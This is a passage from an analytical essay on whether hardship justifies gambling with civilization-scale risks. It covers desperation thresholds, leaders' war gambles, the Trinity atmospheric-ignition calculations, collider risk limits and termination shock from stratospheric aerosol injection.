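The richest person doesn't care, since the bet can't bring them near the threshold. The second person should refuse, because losing would drop them to the threshold and winning would add little. The third should accept, because winning would lift them to the threshold and losing would hardly make things worse. As people get poorer, risk taking should therefore fall and then rise, which gives a V-shaped graph.

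These people have the same taste for danger and value outcomes in exactly the same way. They differ only in where they start. The gamble is sensible for the third person, given what they value, so the model's explanation of why desperate people are tempted depends on the gamble being good for them.

The threshold idea fits some older observations. *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?*, which uses the threshold to model crime, cites W. E. B. Du Bois's description of the poorest people in a Philadelphia community as a "submerged tenth", who were more likely to do dangerous things. In laboratory games, where experimenters can create a threshold by paying only the players who reach a certain score, players mostly take more risks below it and fewer above it. *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* reports a game in which falling below a threshold led players to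 steal. The most they could lose was a small cash bonus.

A gamble with civilization differs from all of these because people still have much more to lose. The model makes the value of resources nearly flat below the threshold because a man who already can't pay his rent loses little more by missing the electricity bill. But he still has his life, and perhaps his children and his hopes of better years. If he could lose those in the bet, the graph would need a second steep drop far below the first, and he would have good reason to refuse, unlike the junco, which risks its life only because the safe choice would also kill it.

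### When poverty makes people more cautious

De Courson and colleagues tested their model on 232 French and 240 British adults, who joined a cost-of-living study in September 2022 and answered a monthly survey for a year. Each month, participants made seven hypothetical choices between a 50% chance of €800 and a certain sum, which rose from €100 to €700. Someone who wanted only the highest average payout would gamble rather than accept €100, €200 or €300, and would be indifferent at €400. Participants took the gamble 2.3 times out of seven on average, so they were somewhat cautious overall.

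Suppose a woman is €300 short of what she needs this month. A guaranteed €400 would cover the shortfall, so she should take it over the gamble. If she is €600 short, the €400 isn't enough, and only the gamble could cover the shortfall.

The researchers measured resources in two ways. The objective measure compared a household's income with its unavoidable costs, such as rent and energy. The subjective measure combined people's own estimates of their risk of becoming destitute, losing a suitable home and losing a suitable job. The table shows how often people gave extreme answers. People count as risk takers if they chose the gamble more than four times, which means they turned down at least one certain sum larger than the gamble's average payout.

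| Group | Risk takers | People who refused every gamble |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 6% | 17.4% |
| Lowest 5% by income and costs | 8.4% | 34.7% |
| Lowest 5% by their own assessment | 12% | 23.7% |

People who felt closest to destitution were twice as likely as the whole sample to be risk takers. But they were also more likely to refuse every gamble, and the refusers outnumbered the risk takers about two to one. On the objective measure of hardship, the rise in risk takers was too small to rule out chance. Hardship seems to push people towards both extremes, but more often towards caution.

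Evidence for the V-shape itself is weaker. It appeared when the researchers fitted two straight lines to the subjective measure, but only 3.9% of the answers fell below the turning point. It did not appear clearly on the objective measure or when they fitted a smooth curve. The researchers suggest that people may know their own situation better than a calculation from income and rent, which leaves out savings and expectations. But an anxious person might both overstate their risk of ruin and gamble more, regardless of their finances. The sample was not representative of either country, and few participants were over 45.

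The survey alone also cannot prove that poverty causes the extremes. People who like to gamble may have become poor by losing, and very cautious people may have become poor by turning down good opportunities. De Courson and colleagues reply that people's answers were only moderately stable from month to month, which would be surprising if risk taking were a fixed part of their character. They also cite a study of Americans over 50 by Akesaka and colleagues, in which those who depended heavily on Social Security were more willing to take risks shortly before their payments arrived, when money was tightest.

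Studies disagree about whether poorer people take more risks or fewer. In rich countries, most have found that people with less income or wealth take fewer risks in experimental gambles. Some studies in poor countries have found the same, but others have found no link or the opposite. Among poor farmers in Madagascar, food insecurity was the best predictor of a willingness to gamble. In three of four groups of herders, the poorest households kept mostly small livestock, which are more productive than camels but more likely to die in a drought.

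Development economists more often worry that poor people take too few risks. A 2001 World Bank report, quoted in *Why Not Borrow, Invest, and Escape Poverty?* (2023), found that households become very risk averse as they approach destitution and avoid risky investments that could lift them out of poverty. A farmer with one field may refuse to plant a better crop, even if he can borrow the money for seed, because he can't survive a single bad harvest. In the threshold model, he is just above the line and has a great deal to lose.

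If a whole society came under this kind of pressure, the average citizen might well become more cautious about a dangerous technology. But the number of people willing to gamble on it could also grow, and a small group may be enough to launch it.

### Gambling for resurrection

A leader can want a gamble that the country would be better off refusing. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, consider a public that knows much less about a war than its leader does. Because the public can't tell whether going to war was a reasonable decision, it judges leaders by the result and removes those who fail. This discourages leaders from starting reckless wars, but it also gives a leader who is losing a reason to keep fighting, since making peace would mean losing office. They call continuing a war for this reason "gambling for resurrection".

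Suppose a country that is losing a war can sign a peace worth 40 to it, but its people will remove any leader who signs. If it fights on, it has a 20% chance of a victory worth 100 and an 80% chance of ruin, worth 0. Fighting on is therefore worth 20 on average, half as much as peace. But the leader will stay in office only if the country wins. If staying in office is worth 1 to him and losing it is worth 0, peace is worth 0 to him and fighting on is worth 0.2 on average, so he is better off fighting on.

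A leader who would suffer personally from failure has more reason to stop fighting. If ruin would also bring a prison sentence that he counts as a loss of 0.5, fighting on is worth 0.2 minus 0.4, or -0.2, and he should make peace.

Extinction would seem an even stronger deterrent, since the leader would die too. But it may not deter him enough if the risk is small. If a technology had a 20% chance of saving his career and a 1% chance of killing everyone, a leader who cared only about himself would ignore the billions of other deaths and use it unless he valued his life more than 20 times as much as his career.

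Downs and Rocke's explanation depends on the public knowing less than the leader. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that leaders can have the same incentive when everyone knows how the war is going. In their model, a leader stays in power by keeping the support of more than half of a group of people, and those people are more likely to give it if the war goes well. If $s$ is the chance that each member of a group of $n$ people supports the leader, the leader's chance of staying in power is approximately

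$$\Phi\left[\sqrt{n}\left(s-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. With 200 people and a 45% chance of support from each, the leader has about a 24% chance of keeping office. A risky attack that is equally likely to move support to 35% or 55% leaves the average unchanged but raises the leader's chance to about 39%. A leader who starts with 55% support would see his chance fall from 76% to about 61% if he took a gamble of the same size. This is much like the desperation threshold, except that the leader is trying to stay above half of the vote instead of above the poverty line.

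Goemans and Fey's main historical case is Germany in the winter of 1916–17. They argue that its political leaders launched unrestricted submarine warfare because they were desperate for an acceptable peace, even though they knew it would probably bring the United States into the war. The British knew how dangerous the submarines were, but would not offer terms that might have made the gamble unnecessary. The United States entered the war in April 1917, and Germany lost. The case suggests that desperate leaders sometimes take such gambles, but one war can't show how often they do. Germany's leaders were also risking defeat, which is much less severe than the end of civilization.

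In both models, a leader gambles because his own position is in danger, whether or not his people are suffering. A secure dictator has no such motive even if his country is starving, while a prime minister facing a corruption scandal might have one even in a rich country. Hard times matter here mainly because they tend to make leaders less secure.

### Public attitudes to geoengineering and AI

Few studies cover dangerous technologies and hardship together. The closest is *Public perceptions and support of climate intervention technologies across the Global North and Global South*, a survey of about 30,000 people in 30 countries that Chad Baum (not Seth Baum) and his colleagues published in 2024. The technologies included ways to reflect sunlight and remove carbon dioxide from the air.

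People in the Global South, broadly the world's poorer countries, expected more benefits from these technologies and supported them more strongly. They were also younger and more likely to see climate change as urgent and themselves as vulnerable to it, which helped to explain the difference, especially for reflecting sunlight. Their sense of urgency and vulnerability fits the idea that hardship makes a risky technology more attractive, but their age has nothing to do with hardship.

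The same people in the South were also more worried that the technologies would weaken efforts to cut emissions, and that reflecting sunlight would divide the risks unfairly between rich and poor countries. These worries suggest that they don't support the technologies recklessly, as people with nothing to lose might. A family whose village floods every few years may support cooling the planet because they think it is safer than going on as before, even if they have no appetite for risk.

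Attitudes to AI show a similar divide between countries. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. People with higher incomes were more trusting, as were the young and the university-educated. If hardship explained the gap between countries, poorer people within each country should be more trusting instead. A more likely explanation is that people in emerging economies expect more good from new technology, perhaps because many have seen it improve their lives quickly.

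The results of the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, *How People Around the World View AI*, are also hard to explain by national wealth. About half of adults in the United States, Italy and Brazil were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, even though Brazil is much poorer than the United States. In South Korea, which is also rich, only 16% were.

Trusting an AI system to answer questions or sort job applications is also very different from accepting a chance that AI will kill everyone. To find out whether hardship changes how much of that risk people will accept, researchers would have to ask the same people the same question before and after their circumstances changed. The French and British survey used this method with its question about an imaginary €800. People tended to take fewer risks when their incomes fell relative to their unavoidable costs.

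## How was the risk handled before the first atomic test?

On 16 July 1945, American scientists exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test called Trinity. Three years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had asked his colleagues whether such an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth. Trinity is the only one of Baum's two historical precedents whose outcome is known.

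Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb, described the episode in a 1991 interview that appears in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. He recalled that Teller came into the office at Berkeley in 1942 and asked what would happen to the nitrogen in the air. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of Los Alamos, thought it a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the two men feared that Hitler's scientists were also working on a bomb, so they decided to continue the work while trying to calculate the risk. Bethe meanwhile worked on the problem and found that igniting the air was "incredibly unlikely". He remembered Teller and Oppenheimer accepting this quickly.

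### Why the air does not burn

Nuclear fusion is the merging of two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one, which can release a great deal of energy. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at enormous speed, which requires extremely hot gas. Teller worried that a bomb would heat some air enough to start fusion, which would then heat the air next to it, and so on around the world.

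Fusion can spread through air only if it releases energy faster than the hot gas radiates it away. The gas loses energy because its electrons give off radiation as they swerve past the nuclei, and most of this radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. A damp log lit at one end can go out for a similar reason, because it loses heat faster than the flame produces it.

The Sun can do this because its radiation must pass through an immense depth of hot gas to escape. Bethe (republished in 2020) explained to worried scientists that a bomb exploded under water could not do the same, even if it made the water as hot as the centre of the Sun.

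The fullest surviving account of the calculation is a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. Where they were unsure of the physics, they exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they collided hard enough, though most such collisions would probably do nothing. Even so, they found that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. In comments that Horgan prints, the nuclear weapons historian Alex Wellerstein says the losses were never less than about 1.6 times the gains. The ratio fell that low only at tens of billions of degrees, about a thousand times hotter than the centre of the Sun.

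No bomb could heat enough air to such a temperature anyway. The fast particles from fusion travel about 57 metres through air before they stop, so a smaller ball of hot air would lose much of its energy to its surroundings. The report estimated that at most 1% of an atomic bomb's energy could heat the air in the necessary way. At that rate, heating a ball 57 metres in radius would have taken roughly 100 million bombs like the one at Trinity.

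The report's conclusion is more tentative. It allows that the atmosphere might burn in some more complicated way, and it ends by saying that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments make further work "highly desirable". Baum treats this last sentence as a sign that the risk made the physicists hesitate before they went ahead. But the report is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report in 1943, which may have made much the same argument, but the 1946 version can't show exactly what anyone thought in July 1945.

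### How sure were they?

Bethe said that his only worry as he waited for the explosion was that the bomb might not go off, because he had helped design the device that started the chain reaction. Enrico Fermi, another physicist, jokingly offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite. But James Conant, a senior official in the bomb programme, had expected a quick flash, and when the light lasted for seconds, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

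Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe was tired of the subject and played down how much concern there had been. Some earlier remarks support this suspicion. Time reported that soon after the war Bethe told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", which is milder than the "absolute nonsense" of his interview. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because at Trinity the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. He may have said this to make the hydrogen bomb sound safe. But in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, he asked a group under Gregory Breit to redo the calculation from the beginning, and they reached essentially the same conclusion.

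The physicists at Trinity therefore seem to have thought ignition very improbable, with good reason, but some of them were less certain than they later remembered.

### Three in a million

The only number attached to the decision comes from a March 1959 feature in the *American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes it at length. Compton told her it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less.

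These statements are somewhat inconsistent. The first sounds like a refusal to take any risk, as in Baum's strict rule for abstention. The second sets a limit on the risk, which means some risk was worth taking to avoid Nazi rule.

Compton's limit was also strict. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. The war was killing more people than that on an average day. Someone who counted only the living should have accepted a far larger risk to prevent a Nazi victory. The limit makes more sense if Compton cared about future generations. Suppose stopping the project would certainly have led to Nazi rule, and Nazi rule would have destroyed 80% of the value of one century. The limit is then consistent with a human future of about 27 million years. If stopping the project carried only a one-in-ten chance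 of Nazi rule, that figure falls to 2.7 million years.

Probably nobody calculated such a risk. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the Los Alamos report contains no probability of catastrophe and no basis for calculating one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe had written in 1976 that ignition was simply impossible, not a matter of probabilities. In the 1991 interview, he said that Compton had never seen the calculations and was still haunted by the idea.

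Retelling has changed the number too. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller than the figure Buck reported. Kent thinks Compton probably did say something like what Buck reported, since Compton never corrected her. If so, the figure is some evidence of how much risk Compton was willing to take, as he remembered it many years later, but not of how much risk there was.

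### After Germany surrendered

Compton weighed the risk against Nazi rule, but that was no longer the alternative by the day of the test, because Germany had surrendered in May. The United States still had a serious reason to continue, but it now concerned Japan, which was close to defeat. According to Baum, the United States believed the bomb could force Japan to surrender without a long and bloody invasion.

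Compton's limit on acceptable risk should have fallen when Germany surrendered. Similarly, a man driving his wife to hospital may be right to run red lights, but if she recovers on the way, he should start stopping at them, even if he is still in a hurry to get somewhere else. If a longer war with Japan would have been a tenth as bad as Nazi rule, Compton's limit should have fallen from three in a million to three in ten million.

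If Buck's story is taken literally, the test failed Compton's own standard, because a risk only slightly below the old limit would have been almost ten times the new one. The test was still acceptable if the real chance of ignition was as close to zero as Bethe thought, but in that case better physics, much more than the emergency, justified it.

The emergency was also smaller than the Americans believed. Inside Science reports that Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, largely for practical reasons. Hitler's armaments minister, Albert Speer, wrote that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler, who had heard about this danger, did not like the thought of ruling a glowing star. For most of the project, the Americans were racing against a programme that hardly existed. They could not have known this for certain, and could only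 act on the dangers they had reason to believe in. But people who take a gamble because of a rival should reassess it whenever they learn more about that rival.

An emergency can start a project that would never have begun in calm times. By the time the emergency ends, thousands of people may have spent years on the work, and stopping can look like a waste. This case shows that the reason for taking a risk can disappear while the risk remains, though one case can't show how often reluctance to waste past work keeps a dangerous project going when it should stop. Anyone who takes a risk because times are desperate should say which danger justifies it, and decide again if that danger passes.

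### When the calculation may be wrong

Bethe's claim that ignition was impossible raises a harder question, which is how far anyone should trust a calculation when a mistake could kill everyone. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a very small calculated risk should never be taken at face value. A calculation gives the chance of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. Let $r$ be the calculated risk, $f$ the chance that the argument is flawed, and $q$ the risk if it is flawed. The full chance of catastrophe is then

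$$(1-f)\,r + f\,q$$

Suppose the estimated chance of a disaster in a report is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is one in 100. The possibility of a flaw then adds $\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100}$, or one in 100,000, to the risk. The total risk is therefore about 10,000 times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

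Assuming a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Physics may be more reliable, but papers can also contain serious mistakes that nobody notices.

The other number is much harder to defend, because nobody can measure how likely a disaster is if an argument fails in some unknown way. In their example, Ord and colleagues use one in 1,000 instead of one in 100, which reduces the total to about one in a million. The formula mainly shows that a figure of one in a billion is believable only if both guesses are extremely small, and it can't be used to calculate the actual risk.

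A flawed calculation could have understated the danger by far more than it overstated it, because a probability of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. There is no known way for a dropped pencil to do this, so not dropping it is just as likely to be fatal. Teller, however, had described a way for an atomic bomb to do it.

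Bethe remarked that igniting the atmosphere was not a matter of probabilities. He was right that the atmosphere either could ignite or couldn't, but there was still some probability that the physicists were mistaken about which.

The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about one in 90 million. Physicists used this approach for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole. They argued that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once. They also argued that if such black holes were stable and dangerous, cosmic rays would already have produced enough of them to destroy stars that still exist.

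Such arguments can give good reason to think a disaster very unlikely, but not as unlikely as some estimates imply. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a study of how courts might handle such experiments, reports that one of the physicists, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$. It is hard to be that sure of anything, including that the calculation contains no errors.

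### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States conducted the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The bomb's designers expected an explosion equal to six million tons of TNT, according to a caption in the reprint of Bethe's *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb*, but it was equal to 15 million. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. *Experiment in Annihilation* records a congressman's remark that the explosion was so far beyond expectations that one might call it out of control.

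The designers understood the general theory, but their model of the explosion left out reactions in lithium-7, part of the bomb's fuel. Ord and colleagues say these reactions supplied most of the energy, and they put the predicted yield at between four and eight million tons. They chose the example because the people who made the mistake were leading experts in a hard science and knew the stakes were high.

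The Castle Bravo explosion was two and a half times as large as expected. An error of that size in the Los Alamos report would have exceeded its smallest safety margin, a factor of 1.6. But that margin already assumed exaggerated reactions, and a bomb two and a half times as powerful would still have been tens of millions of times too weak to heat enough air. Castle Bravo is a good reason to distrust a calculation with a single narrow margin, but a much weaker reason to think that Trinity nearly ended the world.

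### Counting expected deaths

Even if a risk figure is correct, people can misjudge whether it is small enough. Kent found this in the debate over a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some feared the collider might make a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that would turn ordinary atoms into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this would not happen. Two groups also tried to set an upper limit on the risk from observations, pointing out that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

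One group concluded that the chance of catastrophe over ten years was below one in 50 million, and called this a safe and stringent limit. Kent replied that, with six billion people alive, this limit allowed up to 120 expected deaths. No government would approve a physics experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public. The other group's most cautious assumptions allowed 60,000 expected deaths. In an earlier draft, that group had said that a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". It withdrew the claim after Kent criticized it.

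These figures are upper limits, and the real risk may well have been zero. The mistake was to present the limits as reassuring in themselves. Kent suggests comparing them with ordinary safety rules. British policy on nuclear waste capped the yearly risk of killing about five people at one in a million. Treating the whole population at least as carefully would require a yearly risk of catastrophe below about $10^{-15}$, or below about $10^{-22}$ if future generations also count.

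He accepts that a full comparison must include the benefits, which could make somewhat larger risks reasonable. How much larger depends partly on hardship. The knowledge from a collider can wait a few years while physicists look for better evidence of safety, whereas Compton thought he was racing Hitler. A limit of three in a million might be defensible in Compton's situation, though it would be outrageous for a collider. By July 1945, the case for accepting such a risk to test the bomb was somewhere between the two.

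### What a good outcome proves

The atmosphere did not ignite at Trinity or in any of the more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since. Trinity showed that similar bombs would not ignite the air under the same conditions, whereas surviving one round of Russian roulette does not make the next one safer. By the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore laboratory had calculated that even the oceans could burn only if they contained twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they do, and the bomb were at least 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

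The first atomic test did not ignite the atmosphere, but that is very weak evidence that the scientists were right to go ahead. If they had known much less physics, and could honestly have said only that the chance of ignition was below 10%, the test would have ended the same way, but the decision to run it would have been reckless. Nobody would have been left to observe a failure, which also limits what we can infer from humanity's long record of surviving natural dangers.

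The decision has to be judged by what people knew and stood to gain beforehand. The scientists assessed the risk fairly well, since several of them studied it seriously and they had strong physical reasons to expect no ignition. They did less well at weighing the benefit if nobody asked again, after Germany surrendered, what taking the remaining risk would achieve. They also kept the question among themselves, although everyone on Earth was at risk. In 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman, worried about an underwater test, warned that to an outsider the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak".

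The calculations also covered only one way the bomb could end civilization. Teller told Fermi in 1945 that the danger of a hydrogen bomb came from human behaviour rather than nature. Seventeen years after Trinity, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba.

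## Should an overheated world put aerosols into the stratosphere?

Stratospheric geoengineering, or aerosol injection, might prevent a great deal of suffering at a price many governments could afford. But it would be dangerous for as long as it continued, which could be centuries, whereas any danger from the Trinity test lasted only a moment.

### How it would cool the planet

A large volcanic eruption can throw sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. The gas turns into droplets of sulphuric acid there, which reflect some sunlight back into space and cool the Earth for a year or two. High-flying jets could have the same effect if they released sulphur dioxide year after year.

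Particles in the lower atmosphere fall as acid rain within days or weeks, but Roberts (2026), in *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*, says they typically stay in the stratosphere for 12 to 18 months. Sulphur pollution from burning fossil fuels already cools the Earth by accident, because it also reflects sunlight. Roberts puts this cooling at around 0.5 °C, so cleaner air will bring some warming that the pollution now masks.

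Cooling the planet by 0.6 to 1 °C would take about 12 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, according to Geo.tv's *Scientists warn of new risks linked to plan to dim the Sun* (2026). Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, assume that a very large programme would cost $50 billion to set up and $12.5 billion a year to run. The running cost is about $1.50 a year for each person on Earth. This low cost has raised fears that one country might act alone, but a researcher found that rogue players are unlikely to take control, according to Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026).

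Injection would cool the Earth without removing carbon dioxide, so the ocean would keep absorbing the gas and becoming more acidic, which damages sea life. In *Double Catastrophe*, Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013) cite modelling in which injection makes the acidification worse, because the Earth's natural carbon stores take up more carbon when they are cooler. They also expect whiter skies and some loss of ozone, which would cause more skin cancer.

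Lowering the average temperature would not restore every region's old climate. Much of the research assumes injection along the equator, which would cool the tropics too much and the poles too little. A large programme would probably reduce rainfall in monsoon regions, although injection over the Arctic would affect them less. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (Tang and Kemp, 2021) reviews crop studies that disagree about the effect on farming. One suggests that maize yields might rise in China, and another that groundnut yields might fall in India, so a programme that helped most of the world could still harm some Indian farmers.

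### The hardship it would relieve

By 2025 the Earth had warmed by 1.4 °C since pre-industrial times, and current emissions put it on course for around 2 °C by 2050, according to POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the UK Parliament's science office. Ifri's *Solar Radiation Management* cites a United Nations forecast that warming could peak between 2.2 and 3.6 °C this century.

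The Lancet Countdown, a yearly review of climate and health, estimated in 2025 that heat killed about 546,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021. Heat would have killed some of these people even without climate change, but the death rate from heat had risen by 23% since the 1990s.

Humid heat is especially dangerous because people cool themselves by sweating, and sweat evaporates slowly in damp air. The wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, measures heat and humidity together. Baum used a limit of 35 °C, above which people overheat and die unless they can find somewhere cooler. He wrote in 2014 that wet-bulb temperatures never exceeded this limit, but sometimes would over much of the world's land in some scenarios of global warming.

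Later research made both parts of this picture worse. In 2020, Colin Raymond and colleagues reported that weather stations near the Persian Gulf and in Pakistan had already recorded wet-bulb temperatures of 35 °C for an hour or two at a time. In 2022, Daniel Vecellio and colleagues reported that young, healthy adults doing light activity in a heated chamber could not keep a steady body temperature above a wet-bulb reading of about 31 °C in humid air. In hot, dry air the limit was lower still. People past this limit do not die at once, but they keep getting hotter until they rest, cool down or collapse. Older and sicker people probably reach their limits sooner.

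These findings mean the baseline is worse than Baum thought, but they don't show that warming would end civilization. A city with reliable electricity can survive a week of such heat, while a village without it may lose many people. Baum suggests that civilization might be hard to maintain in the hottest regions, or even worldwide. He also points out that people began farming independently in at least seven places during the last 10,000 years, when the climate was unusually stable, although humans had been about as intelligent for far longer. This is some evidence that a stable climate helped civilization begin, but weaker evidence that an established civilization, with irrigation and seed banks, needs one to survive.

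### What happens if injection stops

If the flights stopped, the particles would fall out of the stratosphere and the temperature would rise quickly towards the level it would have reached without them. Researchers call this termination shock. Baum and colleagues cite simulations in which the Earth warms by about 2 °C per decade, ten times the rate of warming when they wrote.

How fast the Earth would warm after a programme stopped depends on how much warming the aerosols had been offsetting. Parker and Irvine use climate models in which about a quarter of the eventual warming arrives within a year of a sudden change, half within a decade, and three quarters within a century. If a programme had been offsetting 0.4 °C, stopping it would add about 0.2 °C over the next decade, which is about the peak rate of warming under an optimistic emissions scenario. Stopping would add 2 °C in a decade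 only if the programme had been offsetting about 4 °C.

Fast warming is worse than slow warming to the same temperature. A farmer who expects her valley to be 2 °C warmer in a hundred years can leave most of the adjustment to her grandchildren. If the same warming comes in ten years, she may have to change crops every few seasons, without knowing which one to plant next.

In 2014, Baum wrote that particles take about five or ten years to leave the stratosphere. Current figures are much shorter. Parker and Irvine give an e-folding time of roughly one year, so about 37% of the particles remain after one year and 37% of those after two. The low end of Baum's range is about right if he meant the time until almost nothing is left, but several times too long if he meant how long a typical particle stays up.

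| Time since the last injection | Particles left, one-year e-folding time | Particles left, five-year e-folding time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 98% |
| 8 months | 51% | 88% |
| 1 year | 37% | 82% |
| 5 years | 0.7% | 37% |

The shorter lifetime would leave people less time to restart the flights, but still some. A rough calculation from Parker and Irvine's figures suggests that if a programme offsetting 2 °C stopped, the Earth would warm by about 0.04 °C in three months and 0.2 °C in a year. A gap of a few months would therefore do little harm, but one of several years would cause most of the first decade's rapid warming.

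### The double catastrophe

Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra describe how termination shock could happen even though governments would have a strong reason to keep the aircraft flying. A first disaster, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, leaves nobody able to continue the injections. The temperature then rises rapidly while the survivors are still struggling with the first disaster.

If many countries could run the programme, the first disaster would have to be enormous to stop it. Baum and colleagues think neither the Second World War nor the First World War combined with the 1918 flu would have been large enough, because both left major industrial countries with their technology intact. A smaller disaster could stop a programme run by one country, but the rest of the world could then take over the injections, or at least cope better with the warming.

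Suppose a pandemic kills most people and ends long-distance trade. The survivors live mainly in farming regions, where they run out of fuel and fertilizer and go back to farming by hand. People lived this way for most of history, so they might well manage if the climate were steady. But the temperature is rising by a degree or two every decade. A few days of extreme heat while the crops are flowering can ruin a harvest, and the scientists who could have predicted next year's weather are dead or have no computers. Even if farmers know which crop they need, they may not be able to get the seed.

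A nuclear war would add a cold period before the warming. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight in addition to the aerosols already in place, and survivors would face rapid warming as both cleared. Tang and Kemp describe this as global frost followed by global furnace, though they note that no study has modelled the two effects together.

Baum and colleagues conclude that they can't rule out human extinction, a modest claim given how little research exists on how people would cope after such a disaster. They also allow that survivors might adapt and build a stronger civilization. Parker and Irvine object that aerosol injection is hardly unique, since losing modern farming or medicine would also make any global disaster worse. But rapid warming would threaten farming almost everywhere at once, whereas people without hospitals can still grow food, and those who lose one region's harvest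 can sometimes move to another.

### The longer it runs, the greater the risk

Baum's main worry is how long the programme might last. If a disaster able to stop injection has a chance $r$ of happening each year, the chance that at least one happens in $T$ years is

$$1-(1-r)^T$$

| Yearly chance of such a disaster | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 63% |
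| 1% | 39.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |

These yearly rates match the range Baum cites for nuclear war. Not every nuclear war would stop injection everywhere, but a pandemic or some other disaster might stop it too, so it is hard to say whether the range is too high or too low. The yearly chance could also change. For example, a long programme would become much safer if countries got rid of their nuclear weapons.

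Starting aerosol injection therefore creates a new background risk, which continues every year until the programme has become small enough to stop safely. This differs from a simple launch risk, which is faced only once, like a patient's risk of dying during an operation.

Parker and Irvine calculate that governments would need 50 years to phase out each degree of cooling if they wanted to keep the extra warming below 0.2 °C a decade. A programme offsetting 2 °C would therefore take a century to end. Termination shock would stop being a serious danger after about 80 years, when only 0.4 °C of cooling was left, but the chance of a disaster able to stop injection during those 80 years would be 7.7% at the lower yearly rate and 55% at the higher one. These figures assume that governments could begin the phase-out immediately. If countries were still emitting large amounts of carbon dioxide,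 they would have to keep adding aerosols to hold the temperature steady.

### Could someone else restart it?

Parker and Irvine think most writers have exaggerated the danger of termination shock. It would happen only if the programme was offsetting a lot of warming, stopped suddenly, and was not restarted for many months. A terrorist attack could destroy some of the aircraft, but a large programme would use hundreds, probably at airfields around the world. Any capable country with spare equipment could take over before the temperature rose much.

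They compare a backup injection system to satellite navigation. The European Union, China and Russia each built their own navigation system, although they could use the American one, because they did not want to depend on it. Countries threatened by termination shock would have an even better reason to pay for a backup. Even a government that had opposed injection would probably want to phase it out slowly, just as an opponent of a nuclear power station would not want to close it by causing a meltdown.

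A disaster would also have to be enormous to make injection unaffordable. Parker and Irvine calculate that world output would have to fall by over 90% before a $50 billion programme cost the 20 largest economies more than 1% of their income. Even after losing 70% of its output, either the United States or China could pay for the programme alone without exceeding 1% of its income. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%.

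This calculation shows that money would rarely be the obstacle. But a country that had lost 70% of its output might have no working refineries, no spare parts for its jets and no pilots willing to leave their families. Its government might also neglect the aerosol injections while dealing with more urgent problems.

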